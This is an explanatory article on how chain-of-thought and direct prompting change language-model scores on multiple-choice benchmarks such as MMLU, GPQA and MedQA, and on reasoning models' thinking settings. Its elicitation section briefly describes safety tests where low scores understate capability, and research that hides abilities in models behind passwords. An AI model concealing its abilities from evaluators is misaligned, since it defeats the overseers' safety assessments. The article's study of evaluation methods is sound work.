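# Chain-of-thought prompting on multiple-choice benchmarks

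## Multiple-choice tests and the two ways of asking

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed list of questions, each with several lettered options, one of which is correct. Researchers use it to measure what a language model knows or can work out. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers with the right letter. A program can mark thousands of answers, which is largely why the format is so common. A model can also score points by guessing. The chance level, the expected score from random guesses, is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

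An evaluator can ask a model a multiple-choice question in two ways. In direct answering, the evaluator asks for the letter immediately. In chain-of-thought prompting, the evaluator gets the model to write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it chooses a letter. The evaluator can do this with an instruction, typically to summarise the information, reason step by step and then choose, or by putting a few solved questions with worked explanations in the prompt. Many evaluators use both the instruction and the examples.

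### One exam question, asked both ways

Here is a question from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, shortened and reworded:

> A nine-year-old boy has acute T-cell lymphoblastic leukaemia with the t(9;22) translocation, an exchange of material between two chromosomes. Three days after chemotherapy he has a high fever and too few neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria. Doctors find no source of infection. Which feature of his case points most strongly to a bad outcome?
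>
> A) Age
> B) Cytogenetics
> C) Fever and neutropenia
> D) Initial presentation

The right answer is B. Cytogenetics is the study of chromosomes, and this translocation goes with a poor prognosis.

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, gave the full version to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from that year. Their direct prompt gives the question and options, then ends with the unfinished sentence "among A through D, the answer is". The model completes the sentence with a letter, which is all the evaluator receives.

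Their chain-of-thought prompt works in two stages. The evaluator first adds "Let's think step by step" or a variant of it after the question, and the model writes out its reasoning. The evaluator then adds "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is" after the reasoning, and the model fills in the letter.

The paper prints the same model's output for the leukaemia question under three different opening phrases. With a phrase calling for inductive reasoning, the model went through the four options in order, wrote that children generally do better than adults and that the translocation goes with a poor prognosis, and chose B. With a phrase about thinking like a medical expert, it wrote that children under ten relapse far more often, and chose A. With a phrase about differential diagnosis, it digressed into possible causes of the fever, listed risk factors for infection, and again chose A.

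### Why text before the letter can change the letter

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes all the text so far, the prompt and its own output alike, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token goes onto the end and the computation runs again on the longer text. The evaluator can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes the draw more or less varied. The probability of a whole output $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

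$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) defines a direct answer as an output that contains only the answer, and a chain of thought as a longer output with the answer somewhere inside it. In both cases the evaluator needs a rule for finding the answer, called answer extraction, though the rule for direct answers is usually simpler.

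With the direct prompt, the model has to produce the letter from the question alone, while with the chain-of-thought prompt, the letter also depends on everything the model has written since the question. A sentence linking t(9;22) to a poor prognosis makes the model more likely to answer B, and a false sentence about children and relapse makes it more likely to answer A.

The benefit is easier to see in arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) includes a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model answered 27. When the same example also showed the working, the model first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, which left only the easy sum 3 + 6 = 9, and it answered 9.

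Chain-of-thought prompting might also help because a longer output gives the model more computation, or because worked solutions in the prompt help it retrieve relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested both explanations on school mathematics problems with two large Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, then answered. In another, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as direct answering. For those models and problems, at least, the gain depended on writing actual reasoning steps before the answer.

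### The formula

Let $q$ be the question, $r$ a piece of reasoning and $a$ an answer. The probability that a model prompted to reason ends on answer $a$ is

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is a sum over every chain of thought it might write. Each term is the probability of writing that chain multiplied by the probability of answering $a$ after it. This sum follows from ordinary probability theory. The two factors match the two stages of the prompt, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes them as two successive draws, first the reasoning given the question and then the answer given both.

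Suppose that on the leukaemia question the model can write only three chains. One is based on age, has probability 0.4 and always leads to A. The other two reach the translocation by different routes, have probability 0.3 each and always lead to B, the right answer. Then $p(A \mid q)$ is 0.4 and $p(B \mid q)$ is 0.6. An evaluator who looks only at the most probable chain marks the model wrong, although the model answers correctly more often than not.

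Real models can write too many chains to add them all up. Most evaluators generate one chain per question and score the letter that follows. Liévin and colleagues also estimated the sum by sampling up to 100 chains for a question and calculating the share that ended on each answer. Self-consistency, a method that later became common, takes the most frequent answer in such a sample as the model's choice.

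The formula holds within one prompt, but the direct prompt can yield different probabilities because the model computes its letter from different text. If both prompts always yielded the same probabilities, evaluators would have no reason other than cost to prefer one.

### Where the method came from

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a model to show its working mostly trained it on written solutions, which are expensive to collect. Wei and colleagues, at Google, instead put a few solutions into the prompt and left the model unchanged. A prompt with a few solved examples is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. Wei's team wrote eight worked examples by hand for most of their mathematics tests, but for AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, they took four from its training set. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside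 a model) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

Four months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with a single phrase, "Let's think step by step". They introduced the two-stage prompt described above. For multiple-choice questions, they took the first capital letter in the model's final completion as its answer. On AQuA, which has five options and a chance level of 20%, the phrase raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 22.4% to 33.5%.

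Liévin and colleagues tried the phrase on medical exams that July, when few researchers had tested large language models on medical questions. It did little for InstructGPT, raising its score by about one point on the American licensing questions and lowering it by about three on Indian entrance exams.

By 2024, as Sprague and colleagues point out, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 no longer needed a request to write out steps on reasoning problems. Instead, researchers had to request a direct answer, with an instruction such as "immediately generate the answer". Sprague and colleagues tracked where in the output the answer appeared, to make sure that their direct prompts produced it early. Reasoning models go further, because developers train them to write a long chain of thought before answering.

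### Elicitation, and what a low score means

Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code, scored 52.5% on the American licensing questions when Liévin and colleagues asked it directly with no examples. It scored 60.2% with five worked examples in the prompt and a majority vote over 100 chains of thought per question. The pass mark is about 60%, so whether the same model can pass depends on the prompt and the use of voting.

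Elicitation covers all the choices of prompt, sampling and settings by which an evaluator tries to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes giving the model access to tools, choosing the best of several candidate responses, and having copies of a model criticise one another. Its checklist includes trying every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

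A benchmark score therefore measures how a model performs under one procedure. A high score shows that the model can do the task, provided that lucky guesses or memorised questions do not explain it, but a low score does not show that the model cannot, because it might succeed if asked in a different way.

Asking for the answer alone can understate what a model knows, which is a nuisance on a leaderboard but the central difficulty in a safety test, where a low score is reassuring. A developer might give a model a four-option virology test to show that it lacks the knowledge to help someone make a pathogen. If the developer asks for letters alone and the model scores 27%, it appears to be guessing. But if the same model would have scored 50% with room to reason, the low score results from how the test was given, and anyone with access to the model can ask it to reason.

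*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and that nobody can be certain how far those capabilities exceed it. For misuse, it argues, evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. The two accounts are compatible because a test run yields a lower bound, a safety argument needs an upper one, and elicitation has to close the gap. It can do so only if the evaluator has tried at least as hard, and as skilfully, as the people who will later use the model.

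The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, adopts much the same standard. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to minimising the risk of under-elicitation and to at least matching the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario being tested. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have brought previously hidden abilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release. In the paper's experiments, the researchers hide an ability in a model behind a password, so that they know what there is to find, and then measure how well elicitation techniques bring it out.

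NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the American standards agency released in January 2026 with a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it must still work out what a low score means.

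### The benchmarks

Eight benchmarks recur in research on the two ways of asking.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Options | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams | 4 | about 14,000 test questions |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU, in 14 fields | up to 10 | about 12,000 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 4 | 198 questions |
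| ARC-Challenge | The harder part of a set of school science questions | 4, with rare exceptions | about 1,170 test questions |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks, many of them logic, counting or tracking objects | varies; some tasks have no options | about 6,500 questions |
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 4 | about 1,300 test questions |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4 | about 4,200 validation and 6,100 test questions |
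| PubMedQA | Research questions, each with the abstract of a paper | yes, no or maybe | 500 test questions |

The three medical sets ask different kinds of questions. A MedQA question averages about 117 words and usually describes a patient, as the leukaemia question does. MedMCQA questions average 13 words and rely more on recall. PubMedQA mainly tests reading comprehension, since each question comes with an abstract. A MedMCQA test score requires an official submission, so researchers often report a validation score instead. The two can differ by a few points for the same model, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

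## Which questions gain from step-by-step answers

When a model answers immediately by default, prompting it to work step by step greatly improves its score on questions that need calculation or formal logic. On questions that depend on a remembered fact or everyday judgement, it usually changes the score by a few points at most, and sometimes lowers it. Most of the evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, when nearly all models answered immediately by default. Tests from 2025 and 2026 have mainly added exceptions to these findings.

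### What the published comparisons add up to

Sprague and colleagues (ICLR 2025) first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences for experiments that ran both chain-of-thought and direct prompts on the same model and data. They found 110 such papers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper had tried several prompts of one kind, they used the best of each kind, so a polished chain-of-thought prompt was not compared with a careless direct one. They left out systems that vote over several chains or call outside tools.

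"To CoT or not to CoT?" sorted the tasks into 14 categories by description, without reference to the scores. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other categories, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

Several of the exceptions contain hidden calculation. BIG-Bench Hard gained the most of any dataset outside the three leading categories, and one of its tasks, which looks like a test of spatial sense, mostly requires the model to count steps. The moral scenarios in MMLU also gained. Each contains two separate questions, and the model has to combine the answers to pick an option.

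Sprague and colleagues describe these tasks as symbolic, meaning that people agree on a formal system for solving them, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. There is no agreed formal system for working out where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, although the question takes some thought (the answer is a waterfall). The researchers treat the distinction as a matter of degree, with murder mysteries somewhere in the middle.

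A survey of this kind probably overstates the benefit of chain of thought, since researchers who write about a method tend to choose tasks it suits. The near-zero difference on the remaining tasks is therefore more convincing.

### Fourteen models, twenty datasets

The same team ran its own tests on 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples in the prompt. Step-by-step answers raised scores by an average of 27.6 points on mathematics and 10.9 on symbolic tasks, compared with 4.2 on knowledge, 2.0 on looser reasoning in ordinary language and 0.9 on common sense. The largest mathematical gains came on tests where the answer is a number instead of a letter. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.5% without step-by-step answers and 85.4% with them.

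The multiple-choice sets show smaller gains but the same order. Each cell gives accuracy with direct answering, then with chain of thought.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 74.9 → 68.5 | 87.3 → 86.5 | 84.3 → 85.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.6 → 86.0 | 95.3 → 96.0 | 95.3 → 96.0 |
| MMLU | 67.5 → 72.6 | 83.4 → 87.5 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
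| MMLU-Pro | 38.0 → 44.8 | 55.0 → 72.1 | 57.2 → 73.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 45.6 → 62.8 | 64.5 → 84.6 | 56.9 → 83.6 |

Some of these differences have little to do with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B appears to lose 6.4 points on CommonsenseQA when it writes out steps, but the marking program found no answer in 8.6% of those outputs, compared with 1.1% of the direct ones. GPT-4o Mini seems to gain 10.7 points from steps on ARC-Challenge, but the program couldn't read 10% of its direct answers, while it read all of the step-by-step ones. If an easy test shows a surprising gap, evaluators should first check the answers the program couldn't read.

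The GPQA results also cannot show whether step-by-step answers help, because all 14 models scored between 18% and 29% under both prompts, around the chance level of 25%. Sprague and colleagues class GPQA as mathematical, so it should have shown a clear gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama 2 7B, most likely because of a fault somewhere in the set-up.

### The equals sign

MMLU mixes algebra with law and nutrition, so its average gain of a few points doesn't show which questions benefit. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which questions a model would get right only with chain of thought. Using it, they found that an equals sign in the question or in the model's output predicted this as well as the full classifier did.

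About one MMLU question in ten has an equals sign. The paper's headline figure is that these questions account for as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which is the top of the range across the 14 models. The median share was about 62%, with 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B. On MMLU-Pro, where roughly four questions in ten have an equals sign, the median was about 89%.

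The overall gain $G$ splits into two parts. If $f$ is the share of questions with an equals sign, $g_{=}$ the average gain on those questions and $g_{0}$ the average gain on the others, then

$$G = f\,g_{=} + (1-f)\,g_{0}$$

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's MMLU score by 4.2 points in this analysis. Questions with an equals sign made up 10.3% of the total and contributed 2.4 of those points. This works out to an average gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest.

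The sign often appears only in the model's reasoning, so an evaluator cannot use the rule to sort the questions without first running the longer prompt. Subject labels help, but not always. With Llama 3.1 70B, business questions in MMLU-Pro gained about 24 points, as much as mathematics questions did, because many of them involve calculations with money. For a mixed test, running both prompts on a sample is safer than relying on subject names.

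### Why MMLU-Pro gains so much more than MMLU

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, partly because MMLU scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another. They compared step-by-step and direct answers on both benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, chain of thought | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
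| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 on MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues write that it hurts performance on MMLU, but this overstates their own results. Two of the five models gained a little, and GPT-4-Turbo's score barely changed. Only Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B did clearly worse, and both are small models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

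In Sprague and colleagues' tests, all 14 models scored higher on MMLU with chain of thought. The two teams' chain-of-thought scores for GPT-4o differ by about a point, but their direct-answer scores differ by nearly four. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well each team's direct prompt worked, since a weak direct prompt makes chain of thought look more useful than it is.

The most visible change in MMLU-Pro is the number of options, which is ten for 83% of the questions. This has a small effect of its own on the measured gain. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected score is

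$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

so every point added to $k$ adds $1 - 1/m$ points to the score, which is 0.75 with four options and 0.9 with ten. Lucky guesses hide less of the improvement. But this only turns a gain of 4.2 points into one of about 5, so guessing cannot explain a gain of 17 or 19. Extra wrong options may also make questions harder in ways this simple model ignores, for instance by making elimination less useful.

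To revise MMLU, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on it and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added problems from a website of worked science and engineering exercises, a set of questions that require applying theorems, and college science exams. The website supplied 93% of the engineering questions, many of which need long derivations.

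Sprague and colleagues' breakdown gives a rough idea of how much the new mix of questions matters. If GPT-4o had still gained 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the others, increasing the share with the sign from 10% to 44% would have raised the overall gain from 4.2 to about 11 points. The actual gain was 17.7 points. The difference came from a larger gain on questions with the sign, about 39 points instead of 23, presumably because the problems were harder to solve at a glance. On questions without the sign, GPT-4o gained about one point.

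However, step-by-step reasoning cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know. Wang and colleagues had experts review 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on MMLU-Pro. The experts attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to arithmetic errors.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Solving a word problem involves working out what to calculate and then calculating it. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. Sprague and colleagues separated the two stages to find out which stage chain of thought improves.

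They had models write each plan as a short computer program, or as logical formulas for logic problems. The model then had to state the answer straight from the plan, or work through the plan in steps. In a third version, ordinary software ran it. These are Llama 3.1 70B's scores on GSM8K and on a version with larger numbers:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 39.1 | 12.8 |
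| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2 | 15.8 |
| Plan, then worked steps | 94.7 | 49.7 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 |
| Plan, then software | 94.4 | 68.0 |

Having a plan added only three points. Nearly all the benefit came from carrying out the plan in writing, as in the cafeteria problem. When the numbers were large, software carried out the plan better than the model did. Chain of thought alone will therefore understate what a model can do with ordinary tools on such questions, and an evaluator who wants to measure that should give the model a calculator or a Python interpreter.

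A theorem prover can do worse than chain of thought when the model has trouble translating everyday English into formal logic. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday English, GPT-4o Mini scored 70.4% with chain of thought and 62.6% with a theorem prover, because a quarter of the formulas it wrote would not run.

This account also explains why common-sense questions gain so little. A model may need several facts to answer such a question, but it rarely has to keep track of an intermediate result.

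### Medical questions

In December 2022, it was reasonable to expect that chain-of-thought prompting would help with medical questions as it had with mathematics. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) thought that many medical exam questions required several steps of reasoning, and they worked with clinicians to write the explanations for their prompts. They tested Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with up to five solved examples in each prompt.

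| Benchmark | Direct answering, few-shot | Chain of thought, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | 56.5 | 53.6 |
| PubMedQA | 79.0 | 77.2 |

"Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge" calls the lack of improvement from chain-of-thought prompting somewhat unexpected and does not explain it. The loss on PubMedQA is nine questions out of 500, which may be noise. These figures use one chain per question; a majority vote over 11 chains raised the MedQA score to 67.6%.

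The drop on MedMCQA, whose short questions rely on recall, has since appeared with another model. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, March 2026) reports a larger drop for MedGemma 4B, a small Google model trained on medical text. On 4,183 questions, with no examples in the prompt, the model scored 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first changed 750 answers from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right.

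Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that medical training had already taught the model to go from a question to its answer, and that writing out the reasoning interfered with this. Longer chains also gave errors more chances to accumulate. In one case, the model identified organophosphate poisoning and correctly named atropine as the antidote, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

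Their set-up may account for part of the loss. They capped every output at 256 tokens and marked an answer wrong if their program could not find a letter, so a chain cut off before its final answer counted as wrong. The direct-answer score also varied with the prompt. A simpler prompt that asked only for the answer scored 43.0%, barely above the chain-of-thought result. With three solved examples in the prompt, chain of thought did better, scoring 40.8% against 35.7% for direct answering. The safest reading is that steps do not help this model on recall questions, and that how much they hurt depends on the rest of the prompt.

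Medical questions can be difficult even when a model has the relevant facts, because it must combine them. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) examined such cases. A typical item describes a patient with severe kidney disease who takes a standard dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and asks whether the treatment should protect the kidneys. The model chooses between entailment, contradiction and neutral. When the researchers asked separately whether the dose was dangerous for such a patient, models nearly always identified the danger.

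Average accuracy on the main questions was still only 25%, and chain of thought did not reliably raise it. On questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o Mini went from 22% to 64%, while GPT-4o fell from 32% to 24%. On questions like the metformin one, GPT-4o scored 2% with or without chain of thought. With only ten items of each type, the individual differences mean little, but the results do not support the idea that writing out steps helps whenever a model knows the facts and fails to apply them.

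### Other tasks on which steps hurt

Step-by-step answers do worse than direct answers most consistently on tasks that require inferring a rule from examples, which exam-style benchmarks rarely include. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models sets of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule, such as a transformation of a grid of symbols, and asked for the output for a new input. Direct answering scored an average of 5.1 points higher across nine datasets. On the two datasets where they varied the number of examples, its lead grew as they added more.

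One of several explanations tested for the lower accuracy of step-by-step answers was that reasoning text separates the examples from the answer, which might weaken the model's ability to follow the pattern. To isolate the effect of distance, one experiment had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When the model's own reasoning was moved before the examples, accuracy recovered substantially, though not to the level of direct answering.

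Models were also bad at putting the rule into words, and they applied rules more reliably than they worked them out. On one artificial-language task, models correctly stated and applied the rule in only 5.3% of cases, yet chain of thought produced the right answer in 16.7%. Zheng and colleagues infer that the models were also picking up the pattern without stating it, much as they do when answering directly, and that a wrong written rule then interfered.

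This is a reason for evaluators to be careful with questions that ask a model to continue a sequence or spot a resemblance. It is less relevant to a pharmacology question, where the prompt contains no hidden rule to find.

Whether chain of thought helps can also depend on model size. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) includes scores for five small models on four kinds of task. On spotting anachronisms, chain of thought lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score from 77.6% to 67.2% but raised the 7B version's from 75.2% to 87.0%. On questions about social situations, no model's score changed by more than three points. Sports questions are a partial exception to the rule about calculation, since all five models gained between 7 and 12 points. A model can answer many of them by recalling which sport a player is known for and then checking the claim against it, so writing out even a short chain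 of facts sometimes helps.

Chain of thought can also lower scores when the task is badly explained. Sprague and colleagues tested models on stories from which they had to assign people to jobs. With no example, chain of thought lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 55.2% to 48.8%. With one solved example in each prompt, the model scored 54.4% for direct answering and 90.0% for chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues think the example clarified a complicated final step. Chain of thought still lowered Qwen 2 72B's score by about ten points with the example, so adding one does not always remove the loss, but it is easy to try before concluding that steps hurt.

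### The objection about equal computation

Chain of thought uses more computation than answering directly. In Sprague and colleagues' MMLU runs, direct answers began about 19 characters into the output, while answers after reasoning began between 277 and 834 characters in, depending on the model. They argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, so they do not count chain of thought's 0.7-point advantage on non-symbolic tasks as a win.

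Matching the two is hard. The obvious way is to ask for the direct answer many times and take a vote. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) models repeated sampling as coin tosses, with a fixed probability $p_i$ that the model gets question $i$ right. If answers are simply right or wrong, the majority of a large number of votes is almost certainly right when $p_i$ is above one half and almost certainly wrong when it is below.

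Voting therefore adds almost nothing to a direct prompt. If the model writes only a letter, a large vote settles on the most probable letter, which greedy decoding picks on the first try. But with chain of thought, a vote can change the answer, as in the leukaemia example.

Direct answering therefore needs another source of variety, and Sprague and colleagues suggest combining answers to several different prompts. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried something similar, putting the options in four different orders and taking the majority answer. On 1,000 MedMCQA questions, MedGemma 4B scored 49.0% this way, against an average of 45.1% for a single order. Four short answers take far less compute than one long chain, so if steps add four points on a recall test, an evaluator may be able to get the same gain with less compute by shuffling the options. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*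 (2025) sets out a broader comparison, in which models with and without a reasoning phase each get three or five attempts, or a chance to criticise and revise their answer.

The objection is much weaker for mathematics. No plausible amount of shuffling would raise Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K from 18.5% to 85.4%, and when Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots, the extra tokens did not improve the models' scores. Evaluators need a matched comparison if they claim that reasoning, and not just extra effort, produced the difference, but not if they only want the highest score a model can reach.

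*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) complicates even that claim. Mehrafarin and Konstas studied the hidden states of two small models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. For each question, they found states from the model's own chain of thought that led to the right answer when inserted into the direct prompt, and states that did not. They used the contrast between the two to adjust the direct prompt's last hidden state once, before the model began to write.

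Across 25 tasks, this adjustment raised Llama 3.1 8B's direct-answer accuracy from 46% to 85%. Chain of thought reached 69% and used ten times as many tokens. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for chain of thought. Building the adjustment requires a chain of thought and the correct answer for every question, so the method isn't a fair way to take a test, and some of the gain may come from the correct answers leaking into the adjustment. The results still suggest that small models can reach many of these answers without writing out the full reasoning, but often fail to do so when simply asked for the letter.

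## Models trained to reason before answering

Because developers train reasoning models to reason before answering, a model asked for only the letter may still generate thousands of tokens of reasoning first, often hidden from view. Evaluators can no longer tell from the prompt alone whether an answer is direct, so they also have to check the model's settings.

### How training replaces the instruction

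DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes one version of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own tags. The model produced 16 outputs per question, and the reward for each depended on whether the answer was correct and the tags were used properly, not on the content of the reasoning.

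Training then compared the 16 outputs with one another. If output $i$ received reward $r_i$, its advantage was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and all 16 use the tags properly, each correct output has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

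DeepSeek did not reward length, but R1-Zero's outputs grew longer throughout training, presumably because longer reasoning led to the right answer more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and DeepSeek added more training stages to produce the finished R1. Those stages raised the MMLU-Pro score from 68.9% to 84.0% but lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 75.8% to 71.5%.

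Ordinary models do not reliably get the same benefit from being asked to think. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each question came with two prompts, one requiring a direct answer and the other explicit steps. Thinking helped substantially, but mainly in models trained to reason; ordinary models gained little or did worse. The result is weaker evidence about mathematics, because many of the tasks involve finding and sorting passages, where ordinary models would have little to gain from steps anyway.

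### Switches, effort levels and budgets

Developers call the separate reasoning text "thinking". An evaluator can control it in several ways, depending on the model, and the simplest is an on/off switch. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not think unless the request turns thinking on, Claude Sonnet 5 thinks by default, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 always think. An evaluator who runs the same program on Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 without setting the switch is therefore comparing direct answering with chain of thought, and some of the newer model's apparent improvement may come from this difference in defaults.

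Older Claude models also accept a token budget, a limit on thinking set in each request, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject requests with a token budget, and evaluators set an effort level instead. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At high, the default, the model almost always thinks. At medium or low, it may skip thinking on simple questions.

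Because the model may reason on some questions and not others, a single run at low effort can mix direct answers with reasoned ones, and its average score then doesn't measure the accuracy of either method. Evaluators can count the direct answers by checking the number of thinking tokens included with each response.

The amount of reasoning can vary at a given effort level. A separate token cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a cap large enough for a one-letter reply can cut off a reasoning model before it gives the letter. The 256-token limit in Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical test caused the same problem, but with a reasoning model the truncated text may not be visible.

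The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that an effort level can be a short line of text in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". One program adds a few sentences demanding thoroughness when DeepSeek's model is set to maximum effort. Anthropic also inserts its effort value into the prompt. The setting is thus a kind of chain-of-thought instruction that the developer has trained the model to follow.

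The wording of a prompt still has some influence on whether a model reasons. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a question discourages Claude from thinking, but OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, can reason internally even when the prompt asks for only the final answer. An old direct-answer prompt may therefore suppress reasoning in one model and only hide it in another.

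The labels papers give their prompts can hide this difference. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a "zero-shot" prompt that ends in "Answer:" and a "chain-of-thought" prompt that ends in "Let's think step by step". A model that reasons by default can produce a chain of thought with either prompt, in which case the comparison measures only the effect of the extra sentence.

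### What an explicit request adds

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting on eight models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They asked each model the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 25 times under each prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per model and prompt.

The direct prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The step-by-step prompt was "Think step by step." A third condition added no instruction and dropped the required answer format, to show what each model does by default.

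The table gives the change from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt, in percentage points. The last column counts only questions that the model answered correctly all 25 times.

| Model | Trained to reason | Average accuracy | Right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | +13.5 | significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | no | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
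| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
| o4-mini | yes | +3.1 | no significant change |
| o3-mini | yes | +2.9 | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

This result fills a gap left by Sprague and colleagues, whose GPQA scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were near chance under both prompts.

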